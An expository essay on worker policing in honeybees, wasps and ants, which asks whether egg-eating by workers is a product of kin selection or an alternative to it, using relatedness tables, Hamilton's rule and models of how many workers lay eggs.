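# Worker policing in insect societies: a product of kin selection or an alternative to it?

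## Relatedness, worker egg-laying and policing in insect colonies

A honeybee colony (*Apis mellifera*) has one queen and tens of thousands of workers, who are all her daughters, plus some males in the breeding season. The queen mates with about ten males early in her life and lays nearly all of the colony's eggs. Workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries and can lay eggs. Fewer than one in 1,000 try to, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008). When a worker does lay an egg, other workers usually find and eat it.

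Biologists call this behaviour worker policing, a term that also covers attacks on workers that lay. It occurs in many species of ants, bees and wasps, and is relevant to why workers in these societies give up breeding. One answer is that workers are closely related to the young they rear, and so pass on their genes through brothers and sisters. Another is that a worker does not benefit from laying eggs if her nestmates will eat them. The two are often treated as rivals, but policing itself needs an evolutionary explanation. Kinship may provide one, because a queen with many mates produces workers that are less related to each other's sons than to the queen's. Judging whether policing is an alternative to kinship or a result of it requires knowing how closely the members of a colony are related.

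### Haplodiploid inheritance

In ants, bees and wasps, which belong to the order Hymenoptera, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. This system is called haplodiploidy. Females are diploid, with two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males are haploid, with a single set from their mother. A male therefore has no father, and he can have daughters but no sons.

An unmated worker can therefore have sons but no daughters, with a few exceptions such as the Cape honeybee of South Africa, whose workers can lay female eggs without mating. New queens and workers come from the queen's fertilised eggs, so the conflict over who breeds is about who produces the males. Honeybees rear males in special wide cells, and a worker's egg laid there takes the place of another male egg, either the queen's or another worker's, rather than a sister.

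Haplodiploidy also makes sisters with the same father unusually similar genetically. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical, and all his daughters inherit the same genes from him.

### Kin selection and Hamilton's rule

Sterile workers troubled Darwin because an animal without offspring cannot pass on its traits directly (Châline, 2004, *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*). William Hamilton published the solution in 1964. A gene can spread through the offspring of its carrier's relatives as well as the carrier's own, because relatives are likely to have copies of it. Relatedness measures how much more likely an individual is than a random member of the population to share another's genes. Kin selection is natural selection on a trait through its effects on the reproduction of relatives. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its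 own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by their relatedness to it.

From this Hamilton derived a condition that now bears his name. Selection favours a social act when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the recipient, both in terms of reproduction, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Where the act changes the numbers of several kinds of young, say fewer sons and more sisters, one can weight each kind by the actor's relatedness to it and compare the totals.

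For a worker in a colony with a single queen, the weights depend on the queen's mating number, *k*, which is the number of males that father her daughters:

| Mating number (*k*) | Sister: 0.25 + 0.5/*k* | Own son: 0.5 | Brother: 0.25 | Nephew: 0.125 + 0.25/*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

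The sister value has two parts, one from each parent. A randomly chosen gene in a worker has a 0.5 chance of having come from her mother, and if it did, a sister has a 0.5 chance of having received the same copy, which contributes 0.25. The gene also has a 0.5 chance of having come from her father. A sister with the same father is certain to carry it, and a sister has the same father with probability 1/*k*, so this contributes 0.5/*k*.

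A brother grows from one of the queen's unfertilised eggs, so he is related to the worker only through their mother, and his value is 0.25 however many mates the queen has had. A worker's own son receives half of her genes, so his value is 0.5. A nephew here is another worker's son, and because he receives half of his mother's genes, his value is half of hers. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001), in *Inclusive fitness theory*, give the two values that make up the nephew average as 0.375 for the son of a full sister and 0.125 for the son of a half sister. The more mates the queen has, the more of the nephews are sons of half sisters. The average nephew value equals the brother value when the queen has two mates and falls below it when she has more. Own sons are the most valuable males in every row.

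Biologists adjust the mating number because males father unequal shares of the daughters. They square each male's share, add up the squares and take the reciprocal, so two males that father 90 and 10 per cent of the daughters count as 1.2 mates. For the honeybee, Châline cites genetic work that found an average of 13.8 mates and a corrected figure of 12.4. Such high numbers are unusual. Bumblebees and stingless bees average barely above 1, and wasps of the genus *Vespula*, which includes the common wasp, average 3.68.

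Papers report values for males on different scales, so results that agree can appear to conflict. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, explain how to convert between them. They first give a son a value of 1, because all of his genes come from his mother, a brother 0.5, and a nephew the same value as a sister. They then multiply these values by the value of a male, relative to a female, as a source of genes for later generations. This is 1/(2 − *w*), where *w* is the proportion of males in the population that are workers' sons. If queens produce all the males, it is 0.5, which gives the values in the table. If workers produce all the males, it is 1, because a male then also has grandsons through his worker daughters, and all the values for males are double those in the table. The factor is the same for sons, brothers and nephews, so it affects comparisons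 between males and females but not the ranking among males. All values for males below use the table's scale, on which a worker's own son is 0.5.

By the table's values, a worker that altruistically forgoes three sons gives up 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If her mother mated once, she more than offsets this loss when her labour lets the colony rear more than two extra sisters as queens, since 2 × 0.75 is also 1.5. If her mother mated ten times, the colony must rear more than five. Hamilton at first thought that the relatedness of 0.75 between sisters might explain why worker castes had evolved so often in the Hymenoptera, since a female is related to her own daughters by only 0.5. This idea is now much less persuasive, as Châline explains, because workers also rear brothers, to whom they are related by 0.25. Their average relatedness to sisters and brothers is therefore 0.5, the same as for siblings in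 an ordinary diploid family.

### Egg-eating in honeybees and wasps

Biologists predicted worker policing before they found it. In 1984, Starr suggested that workers should suppress each other's breeding when they are more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, which is the case when the queen has mated with more than two males. Ratnieks developed the idea in a genetic model in 1988. The honeybee was the obvious species to study because its queens mate with 10 to 20 males and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

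In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested for policing by moving male eggs laid by workers in a colony that had lost its queen into queenright colonies, where the queen was alive. The workers there discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs. Visscher reported in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996) that policing allowed fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs to develop. Once the eggs hatched, workers treated the larvae of queens and of workers alike.

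The experiment showed that workers can tell the eggs apart and that they destroy those of other workers. It didn't show how much of this happens in an undisturbed hive, because an experimenter had taken the eggs from another colony and put them in the comb. For a 1996 study of that question, Visscher chose four full-sized colonies in which the queen had an uncommon form of an enzyme and most of her workers had a second form as well. For about a day, a new egg contains only its mother's forms of the enzyme, so a chemical test could identify eggs that the queen had not laid. He put empty male comb into the hives and collected the eggs after either two hours or a 16-hour night. Of the two-hour eggs, 8 out of 413 could not have been the queen's, compared with 4 out of 1,549 overnight eggs.

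Policing causes the drop between the two samples. To estimate how many eggs workers had originally laid, Visscher placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The eggs disappeared at a rate of about 2.6 per cent a minute, so half were gone in less than half an hour. From this rate, and allowing for worker-laid eggs that the test could not distinguish, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs. This is an extrapolation from twelve identified eggs, and his data were compatible with anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Still, the estimate is far above the 0.1 per cent of adult males that are workers' sons, and Wenseleers and colleagues calculate from this difference that honeybees destroy about 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs.

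Very few workers lay this 7 per cent. Visscher estimated that about 0.01 per cent of workers do, or three or four bees in a colony of 35,000. He also dissected 3,176 workers from three other colonies and found none with a full-sized egg in her ovaries. So honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs, and almost none of them lay any. Egg-eating does not directly cause this restraint, because a worker whose egg is eaten is unharmed and can lay again.

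Policing is easiest to see in a smaller society. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, moved wild nests into boxes with an infrared camera underneath and filmed eight colonies of 37 to 184 workers for 16 hours each. A wasp inspecting a cell puts her head in for about three seconds, while one eating an egg keeps it there for about 40 seconds and moves it up and down or round. Workers laid around half of the male eggs in these nests. Within 16 hours, 91 per cent of all worker-laid eggs were gone, most of them in the first 40 minutes or soon after, while 96 per cent of the queen's eggs were unharmed. The queen and the workers each did about half of the eating. Some wasps intervened earlier, seizing a laying worker and trying to sting her or push her off the cell. Workers stopped 43 of the 299 recorded laying attempts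 this way, and queens another 19. In five cases the attacking worker had just laid an egg herself, so not all workers that attack layers are sterile.

In queen policing, the queen destroys workers' eggs or attacks the workers that lay them. This is easy to explain, since a queen is related to her own sons by 0.5 but to her workers' sons by only 0.25, however many males she has mated with. Queen policing occurs in species with small colonies, such as bumblebees, paper wasps and some ants, where one female can keep watch on the brood. In the common wasp, with up to 3,000 workers, and in honeybees, with up to 50,000, the workers do the policing, and they can be just as thorough as a queen. Foster and Ratnieks (2001), in *Convergent evolution of worker policing by egg eating in the honeybee and common wasp*, report that in tests on the wasp, 4 of 120 worker-laid eggs remained after an hour, compared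 with 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs.

Policing depends on workers telling worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, probably by a chemical mark on the queen's eggs. Experience can alter their response, at least in ants. In the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*, groups of workers at first left 4 per cent or fewer of worker-laid eggs alive after a day. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* (2024) describes experiments in which some groups then lived with worker-laid eggs. After nine weeks, 77 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived in these groups, compared with 24 per cent in groups that had lived with queen-laid eggs.

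### Two opposite predictions

When a queen mates with more males, her workers are less related to one another. Andrew Bourke and Francis Ratnieks reached opposite conclusions in 1988 about how this affects the number of workers that lay eggs. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, point out the contradiction and note that both had argued in words, without a model of how many workers should lay.

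Bourke expected more selfish egg-laying by workers in colonies with low relatedness. A worker that lays tends to stop working; in one American yellowjacket wasp, observers never saw laying workers forage. The colony then rears fewer young, and that loss matters less to a worker the less she is related to them. Her relatedness to a sister is 0.75 when the queen has mated once and 0.30 when the queen has mated with ten males. The gain from laying also rises as relatedness falls. A worker whose egg replaces another worker's egg exchanges a nephew for a son, which is worth 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 when the queen has mated once and 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 when she has mated with ten males. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so both effects should make honeybee workers among the most likely in the Hymenoptera to lay.

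Ratnieks started from the same fall in workers' relatedness to nephews, but compared nephews with brothers. When a queen has mated with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.15 to nephews and 0.25 to brothers, so she gains when the colony rears the queen's male eggs instead of other workers' eggs. Selection can therefore favour eating the workers' eggs. Once most workers do this, a worker that lays gives up work for the colony to produce eggs that almost never hatch. Low relatedness should then lead to policing, which should reduce laying.

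The bees known at the time seemed to fit Ratnieks's prediction better. Workers' sons are rare in honeybees, whose queens mate many times, and common in some bumblebees and stingless bees, whose queens usually mate once. But multiple mating and policing both arose early in the honeybee lineage, as Ratnieks and colleagues acknowledge, so these species provide only one independent comparison, which is weaker support than their number suggests. The contrast also doesn't refute Bourke's argument, which concerns what a worker stands to gain when her eggs have a fair chance of survival, because workers' eggs have almost no chance in a honeybee colony with a queen.

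## The view that low relatedness selects for policing

In the 1980s, Starr, Ratnieks and others developed the argument that workers police because they are less related to the eggs they destroy than to the eggs they spare. If they are right, policing and kinship are not separate causes of cooperation, though biologists often treat them that way. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes that repression of competition within groups "joins kin selection as the second major force" behind cooperation. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues say that inclusive fitness benefits can favour cooperation among kin, and that "alternatively" policing can enforce it.

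Starr's version is only two sentences long, and *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) quotes them. He wrote that workers "should prefer that the queen lay all the male eggs" when the mating number is above two, and that one would therefore expect them "to interfere with each other's reproduction". He did not calculate whether a gene for such interference would spread. Woyciechowski and Lomnicki did so in 1987, and Ratnieks in 1988.

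### The two-mating threshold

Suppose a worker eats an egg that another worker has laid, and the queen then lays a male egg in the empty cell. The colony rears as many males as before, but one of them is now the policing worker's brother instead of her nephew. Her relatedness is 0.25 to a brother and 0.125 + 0.25/*k* to an average nephew, where *k* is the queen's mating number. Her gain is therefore

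0.25 − (0.125 + 0.25/*k*) = 0.125 − 0.25/*k*,

which is zero when *k* is 2.

| Mating number (*k*) | Chance that the layer is a full sister | Brother | Average nephew | Gain from policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The threshold is two mates because the colony contains both full and half sisters. A worker is related to a full sister's son by 0.375, so replacing him with a brother (0.25) lowers her relatedness to the male by 0.125. She is related to a half sister's son by 0.125, so replacing him raises it by 0.125. Because the loss and the gain are equal, selection favours policing if more than half of the eggs she eats come from half sisters. When the queen has ten mates, nine eggs in ten do. The average gain per egg can never exceed 0.125, and four mates are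 enough to reach half of that. Going from ten mates to twenty raises it only from 0.10 to 0.1125.

This reasoning assumes that a worker cannot tell a full sister's egg from a half sister's. If she could, she would do best to eat only half sisters' eggs whenever the queen had more than one mate. Bourke (1988), in *Worker Reproduction in the Higher Eusocial Hymenoptera*, noted that workers might recognise and favour their closest relatives among the brood, which researchers were then studying. The egg-eating experiments in honeybees and wasps show only that workers distinguish the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs, which is all the argument requires. The argument also assumes that policing changes neither the number of young the colony rears nor the proportion of males among them.

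### Why low relatedness is not enough

Selection for policing comes from the difference between a worker's relatedness to her brothers and her relatedness to her nephews. When a queen has extra mates, her workers are less related to their nephews but no less related to their brothers. Biologists often say that low relatedness favours policing, which is imprecise because only relatedness to nephews falls.

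Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, give a formula for this difference that also covers colonies with several queens. Because a worker's relatedness to a male is half her relatedness to his mother, her relatedness to workers' sons minus her relatedness to queens' sons is

(*r*<sub>workers</sub> − *r*<sub>queens</sub>)/2,

where *r*<sub>workers</sub> is her average relatedness to other workers and *r*<sub>queens</sub> is her average relatedness to the colony's queens. Policing pays when this is negative, which means that workers are more related to the queens than to each other. In a colony with one queen, a worker's relatedness to her mother is 0.5, and her relatedness to other workers falls below 0.5 once the mating number passes two.

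In a colony with ten unrelated queens, each mated once and contributing equally to the brood, the average relatedness among workers is 0.75/10 = 0.075, far below the honeybee's 0.30. Yet selection does not favour policing there, because a worker's relatedness averages 0.0375 to workers' sons and only 0.025 to queens' sons. If each queen had ten mates instead, a worker's average relatedness to workers' sons would fall to 0.015 and selection would favour policing, but the worker would gain only 0.01 in relatedness per egg replaced, a tenth of the gain in a colony with one such queen. So although extra fathers and extra unrelated queens both lower relatedness among workers, in a honeybee-like colony extra fathers strengthen selection for policing and extra unrelated queens weaken it. As the number of unrelated queens grows, a worker's relatedness to every male in the nest approaches zero, and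 so does her gain from replacing one male with another.

In 1988 Bourke treated extra queens and extra mates alike, because both lower relatedness and so should encourage workers to lay eggs. Treating them alike is reasonable for egg laying, but the effect of extra queens on policing depends on whether the queens are related to each other.

Ratnieks and colleagues point out that when a colony has several related queens, selection can favor policing at mating numbers below two. Suppose a colony has two queens that are full sisters and contribute equally. A worker's relatedness to the queens averages 0.44 (0.5 to her mother and 0.375 to her aunt). If each queen has mated once, her relatedness to the other workers averages 0.47 (0.75 to her mother's daughters and 0.19 to her aunt's), so selection does not quite favor policing. It begins to do so at a mating number of about 1.14. With three such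 sisters as queens, the averages are 0.42 for queens and 0.375 for workers, so selection favors policing even if each queen has mated only once. This happens because a worker is much more closely related to an aunt's son than to the son of an aunt's worker daughter.

Unequal paternity makes selection less likely to favour policing, because it lowers the effective mating number. If three males father 70, 20 and 10 per cent of a queen's daughters, the effective mating number is 1.85. A worker's average relatedness to her nephews is then 0.26, slightly higher than her relatedness to a brother, so relatedness alone would select against policing even though the queen has mated three times. A queen with two mates cannot have an effective mating number above two, however the males share paternity.

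Workers can produce many of a colony's males even where the mating number is above two and relatedness therefore favours policing. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports that queens of this species mate with two to four males. The average mating number is 2.82, which gives a gain of about 0.04 per egg. But in one colony with a living queen and a mating number of 3.53, workers produced 12 of the 18 males examined. One possible reason is that the nests have many rooms with only a few workers in each, so laying workers can escape attention. Another is that policing might lower colony efficiency in this species. Data from one colony are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

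Queen policing has no such threshold, because a queen gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for each worker-laid egg she replaces with her own, however many mates she has had. This is twice the most a worker could gain. When the queen has mated once, her interests conflict with those of her workers, who lose 0.125 by the same replacement. Both gain from it when she has mated more than twice. Bourke notes that the conflict also ends if the queen dies, because she can have no more sons and grandsons are better for her than no males at all.

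Fathers always lose from policing, because a male has no sons and his genes can reach the colony's males only through the sons of his worker daughters. Some biologists have suggested that males might induce their daughters to lay eggs, but Bourke knew of no evidence for this.

### How a gene for policing spreads

Comparing relatedness shows which males a worker should favour, but one can also calculate directly whether a gene for policing becomes more common. Woyciechowski and Lomnicki did this for dominant genes, which affect a worker that has one copy, and recessive genes, which require two. They found that workers should rear nephews when the queen mates once, that selection is neutral when she mates twice, and that workers should rear only brothers when she mates more than twice. Ratnieks modelled a rare dominant gene and reached essentially the same result when policing does not affect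 colony efficiency.

Olejarz and colleagues later derived exact conditions for any number of mates, on the assumption that these share paternity equally. Let *p*(*z*) be the proportion of a colony's males that are the queen's sons when a fraction *z* of the workers police. If policing leaves colony efficiency unchanged, their condition for a rare dominant gene to spread simplifies to

*p*(1/2) > *p*(1/*k*).

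Since *p* rises as more workers police, this is true only when *k* is greater than 2.

One can see where the condition comes from by following the gene through the colonies where it occurs. While the gene is rare, nearly every colony that has it received it either from the queen or from one of her mates:

- If the queen has one copy, half of her workers inherit it and police. Half of her sons carry the gene, compared with a quarter of the workers' sons. Each time policing replaces a worker's son with a queen's son, the gene gains an average of 1/4 of a copy.
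- If one of the queen's *k* mates had the gene, a fraction 1/*k* of the workers police. None of the queen's sons carry it, but 1/(2*k*) of the workers' sons do. Each replacement therefore loses the gene an average of 1/(2*k*) of a copy.

If the gene is equally common in males and females, there are *k* colonies with a carrier father for every two with a carrier queen, because a queen has two sets of chromosomes and each of her *k* mates has one. If the police replace one egg in each colony, the total gain is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 and the total loss is *k* × 1/(2*k*) = 1/2. Since these are equal, the outcome depends on how many eggs the police replace in each kind of colony. Half of the workers police in colonies where the gene gains. With three mates, only a third police where it loses, so the gene spreads. With one mate, all of them police where it loses, so it disappears. With two mates, half do,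 and the gains and losses cancel.

Olejarz and colleagues thus confirm the threshold when policing has no effect on colony efficiency, and they find the same threshold for recessive genes. However, they deny that this result supports inclusive fitness theory. Woyciechowski and Lomnicki, like Ratnieks, tracked gene frequencies and never calculated anyone's inclusive fitness. Olejarz and colleagues also argue that the theory requires each individual to make a separate, well-defined contribution to the reproduction of every other, and that this is rarely the case. By contrast, *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* presents queen policing as a prediction of kin selection theory and cites the same two models for the relatedness argument about workers.

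Much of this dispute is about methods of calculation. Olejarz and colleagues accept that a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other individuals to reproduce, and that comparing relatedness can suggest useful hypotheses. In the example above, a gene that makes workers police spreads through their brothers at the expense of their nephews. This is kin selection, meaning natural selection through effects on the reproduction of relatives, whether or not one calculates an inclusive fitness for each worker. Wenseleers and colleagues report in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* that exact genetic models gave numerically identical results to their inclusive fitness model in all cases. They modelled egg-laying, though, so their result does not show that the two methods must agree about policing. The objection is stronger where the effects of several workers do not add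 up, for example if colony efficiency is highest when only some of them police.

### From mating number to fewer laying workers

The argument that policing and kin selection are not rivals can be written as a causal chain:

higher mating number → lower relatedness to nephews than to brothers → policing → fewer laying workers.

Woyciechowski and Lomnicki skipped most of this chain and concluded that multiple mating should favour workers that do not reproduce. But a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, twice her relatedness to brothers. Her preference for brothers over nephews gives her a reason to stop other workers from laying, but not to stop laying herself. She lays less because the other workers have the same preference and eat her eggs.

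A honeybee worker is related to a son by 0.5 and to a brother by 0.25, so she gains 0.25 if her egg replaces one of the queen's male eggs and survives. If her nestmates eat 99 of every 100 worker-laid eggs, her expected gain is only 0.0025. Suppose that laying also makes her neglect work, so the colony rears fewer new queens, which are her sisters and related to her by 0.30. Laying would then benefit her only if it reduced the number of new queens by less than 0.83 without policing, or by less than about 0.01 with it.

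In Hamilton's rule, not laying is the altruistic act and *C* is what the worker gives up by it. Policing cuts *C* a hundredfold in this example, while her relatedness to her sisters remains 0.30. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that coercion works mainly by changing what individuals gain and lose from selfish and altruistic behaviour, and is therefore part of inclusive fitness theory. They add that coercion itself depends on kinship. In their view, its importance makes explanations based on inclusive fitness more complex than people often realise, but does not refute them.

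Kinship also matters for what workers do instead of laying eggs. If a worker had no relatives in the nest, policing could make her eggs worthless, but she would gain nothing through kin by rearing the colony's young. Honeybee workers do gain, because the young are their sisters and brothers. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* describes coerced workers as "not working as slaves".

The last step in the chain usually takes many generations, as selection favours workers that are less inclined to lay. Olejarz and colleagues think individual workers are unlikely to respond to policing by laying less. Attacks on laying workers can act faster because, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, they shrink the victim's ovaries in some ants.

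The 1980s models of Woyciechowski and Lomnicki and of Ratnieks predict when selection favours policing. Those of Wenseleers and colleagues predict how many workers should lay at a given level of policing, but do not let policing evolve at the same time. Neither set of models includes a possible feedback. A worker gains from policing only when there are eggs to eat, so selection to maintain policing weakens as fewer workers lay. In honeybees this selection may still be substantial, since by Visscher's estimate workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs.

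### A broad claim and a narrow one

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The broad claim is that policing evolves by kin selection, through its effects on the reproduction of the workers' relatives. The narrow claim is that multiple mating favours policing by making workers less related to nephews than to brothers.

The broad claim can be true where the narrow one fails. Ratnieks and Wenseleers name two main benefits of coercion. It can make the young that the colony rears more closely related to those who coerce, and it can increase the number of young. The narrow claim concerns only the first benefit. But the extra young are also relatives of the workers, so a gene for policing can spread by increasing their number even if the queen has mated once. Foster and Ratnieks (2001) observe in *The effect of sex-allocation biasing on the evolution of worker policing* that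 policing does occur in such colonies, where workers kill closer relatives than they spare. These cases show that multiple mating is not necessary for policing, but not that policing evolved without kin selection. Hammond and Keller, who doubt that relatedness explains which species have workers' sons, place both benefits within Hamilton's rule.

However, the broad claim is not true by definition. A worker might eat other workers' eggs to make room for her own, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that policing workers in some species lay eggs. If this were the only benefit, policing could evolve among unrelated workers.

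The narrow claim is easier to test because it gives a specific threshold. Its supporters also predicted policing before anyone had found it in honeybees. Ratnieks and colleagues consider predicting new phenomena an important test of a theory, since it is easier to devise an explanation for known behaviour. But one successful prediction in a species whose queens mate with many males does not establish that policing depends on mating number.

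Olejarz and colleagues object that biologists interpret the evidence unevenly, counting policing as support for the relatedness argument in species whose queens mate with many males but attributing it to some other benefit in species whose queens mate once. The theory partly justifies this. When the queen mates once, a worker is less related to a brother than to a nephew by 0.125, and a large enough benefit to the colony can outweigh that difference. When she mates with more than two males, relatedness already favours policing, and any benefit to the colony strengthens the case for it. Under the narrow claim, a species with many matings and no policing would therefore be harder to explain than one with a single mating and thorough policing, unless policing harmed the colony or workers could not carry it out. But if other benefits can account for policing when the queen mates once, they might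 also account for it when she mates ten times. To support the narrow claim, biologists need to show that policing is more common where workers are less related to each other's sons than to the queen's.

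## The view that enforcement is an explanation in its own right

Kinship may explain why workers eat each other's eggs without explaining why so few workers lay. A honeybee worker's relatedness to the sisters she rears is only 0.30, which seems too low to make her voluntarily give up having sons, yet fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries to lay. Some biologists therefore treat enforcement as a separate explanation alongside kin selection. Enforcement is any behaviour that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour by others, and policing is one kind.

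For years the case for this view rested on verbal argument. In 2003, Frank noted that nobody had studied theoretically when workers should respond to policing by laying fewer eggs. Wenseleers and colleagues did so a year later in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*. Their model gives the proportion of workers that should lay eggs at any level of relatedness and policing.

### How many workers would lay if nobody policed

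In the model, workers that lay eggs do no work. If a proportion *z* of the workers lay, the colony produces (1 − *z*)<sup>*h*</sup> times as many new queens and males as it would if all of them worked. The exponent *h* sets how sharply output falls as more workers lay. When *h* is 1, a colony in which 10 per cent of workers lay loses 10 per cent of its output, and when *h* is 2 it loses 19 per cent.

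A honeybee worker can lay about ten eggs a day and a colony might rear 50 males a day, so five laying workers could supply every male egg it needs. Additional laying workers do not increase the number of males. They only compete over whose sons are reared, and the colony loses their labour.

The evolutionarily stable level of laying is the one at which a worker does equally well by laying or by working. Suppose that the colony is large, has a queen and has no policing. Thousands of workers then lay, the queen's male eggs are a tiny minority, and nearly all males are workers' sons. A male in such a population counts for twice his value on the usual scale, so a son is worth 1 and a nephew is worth *r*, the same as a sister. If a worker in a colony of *n* workers switches from working to laying, two things change:

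- She fathers no one, but becomes the mother of about 1 in *zn* of the males, which would otherwise have been her nephews. She gains 1 − *r* on each.
- The colony loses a fraction *h*/((1 − *z*)*n*) of its output. She loses that fraction of the nephews and of the sisters reared as queens, and each is worth *r* to her.

The model gives the colony's males and its new queens equal weight, so the gain and the loss balance when

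(1 − *r*)/*z* = 2*hr*/(1 − *z*).

With *h* = 1, the stable proportion of laying workers is

*z* = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

In a colony without a queen, the unmated workers cannot produce new queens, so a worker that stops working reduces only the colony's production of males. The 2 disappears from the equation, and the stable proportion becomes 1 − *r*. Laying is more common in queenless colonies because it does less harm to the layer's relatives.

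| Mating number | Relatedness among workers (*r*) | Workers laying, queenright colony | Workers laying, queenless colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 54% | 70% |

Bourke was therefore right about colonies without policing, where lower relatedness does lead to more laying. The table also gives the amount of voluntary altruism, meaning the altruism selection would favour without policing. In a honeybee colony, 46 per cent of workers would then refrain from laying for the sake of their relatives, whereas more than 99.9 per cent actually refrain.

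In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, whose queens mate once, about 14 per cent of workers lay when the queen is alive and 25 per cent after she is gone, as the model predicts for a species with little or no policing. The model predicts output less well. With these proportions laying and *h* = 1, queenless colonies should produce about 87 per cent as much as queenright colonies of the same size (0.75/0.86), but they produce only 75 per cent. Laying may do more damage than *h* = 1 implies, or losing a queen may reduce output in other ways.

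Other species fit less closely. After losing their queen, 36 per cent of honeybee workers and 25 per cent of common wasp workers have active ovaries, whereas the model predicts 70 and 50 per cent. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe a later honeybee figure of about 40 per cent as close to the predicted 54 per cent, but that prediction is for unpoliced colonies that still have a queen. One way to close the gap is to assume that laying does more damage. With *h* = 4, the model predicts that 37 per cent of workers lay in a queenless honeybee colony. It also predicts 23 per cent in an unpoliced colony with a queen, which is still more than 200 times the observed level.

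In the honeybee, relatedness alone could make worker laying as rare as it is only if laying harmed the colony more than is plausible. In a colony of 35,000 workers whose queen lays male eggs 25 times as fast as a laying worker does, *h* would have to be about 440 for relatedness alone to limit laying to 0.1 per cent of workers. Those 35 laying workers would then have to reduce the colony's output by more than a third.

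### How policing removes the incentive to lay

Policing reduces the number of sons a worker gets from laying, but not the harm done by her idleness. To find when a worker no longer gains by laying, we can consider a colony in which no worker lays until one begins. *P* is the proportion of worker-laid eggs that the police eat, and *q* is the queen's rate of laying male eggs relative to one worker's. The queen produces practically all the males in this colony, so the usual scale applies.

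The worker's surviving eggs replace a fraction (1 − *P*)/*q* of the queen's sons, and she gains 0.5 − 0.25 on each. Her idleness costs the colony a fraction *h*/*n* of its brothers, worth 0.25 each, and of its sisters, worth *r* each. Laying does not pay if

0.25(1 − *P*)/*q* < (*h*/*n*)(0.25 + *r*),

which means that *P* must exceed

1 − *h*(1 + 4*r*)*q*/*n*.

For the honeybee colony above, with *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 1, this is 1 − 2.2 × 25/35,000, or 99.8 per cent. For the European hornet, with about 400 workers, a relatedness of 0.67 and a queen that lays only 2.5 times as fast as a worker, it is 97.7 per cent. Large colonies need more thorough policing because one worker's labour makes less difference to them.

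In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers and colleagues argue that when others enforce a rule, selection favours individuals that conform to it. They call this acquiescence. They calculate that without policing about 19 per cent of hornet workers and 33 per cent of common wasp workers should lay eggs, but fewer than 2 per cent of workers in either species have active ovaries. They write that such low levels "must be evolutionary responses to policing and not to kinship alone".

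The honeybee is a harder case than this suggests. The same researchers estimate that honeybees destroy about 99 per cent of worker-laid eggs, which is below the threshold of 99.8 per cent. The model is extremely sensitive to this small shortfall. With the same honeybee values and 99 per cent policing, its stable proportion of laying workers is 47 per cent, hardly less than with no policing.

This happens because policing gives the queen's eggs an advantage over workers' eggs but does not change each laying worker's share of the surviving worker-laid males. If 16,000 workers lay, each competes mainly with the others. Even after policing workers have eaten 99 of every 100 worker-laid eggs, the rest outnumber the queen's by more than six to one. For the same reason, workers in a queenless colony could eat each other's eggs indiscriminately without changing anyone's incentive to lay.

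So the model shows that policing *can* bring laying to zero, but at the measured level of policing it predicts more laying than honeybees show. Raising the cost of laying to *h* = 4 narrows the gap, lowering the prediction at 99 per cent policing to 10 per cent. The true rate of egg-eating may also be higher than 99 per cent, although the top of Visscher's range for worker-laid eggs implies only about 99.4 per cent. The model also leaves out honeybees' known attacks on laying workers, which Wenseleers and colleagues accept could reduce laying further.

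What happens when a colony loses its queen is independent evidence for the role of policing. In the model, the lower cost of laying in queenless colonies raises the share of workers that lay only from 54 to 70 per cent. In real honeybee colonies the share rises from 0.1 per cent or less to 36 per cent, and policing breaks down at the same time. The queen's scent might suppress the workers' ovaries directly, but Wenseleers and colleagues think workers only use it to detect whether she is alive, and then act in their own interest.

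### Larvae that could become queens

Bees also provide a comparison in which relatedness stays roughly the same and enforcement varies. A female larva would usually do better to become a queen than a worker, because she would be more closely related to her own young than to her sisters' young. In honeybees, adult workers prevent most larvae from becoming queens by giving them too little food. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that 56 per cent of honeybee females should become queens if larvae could choose, but about 0.01 per cent do.

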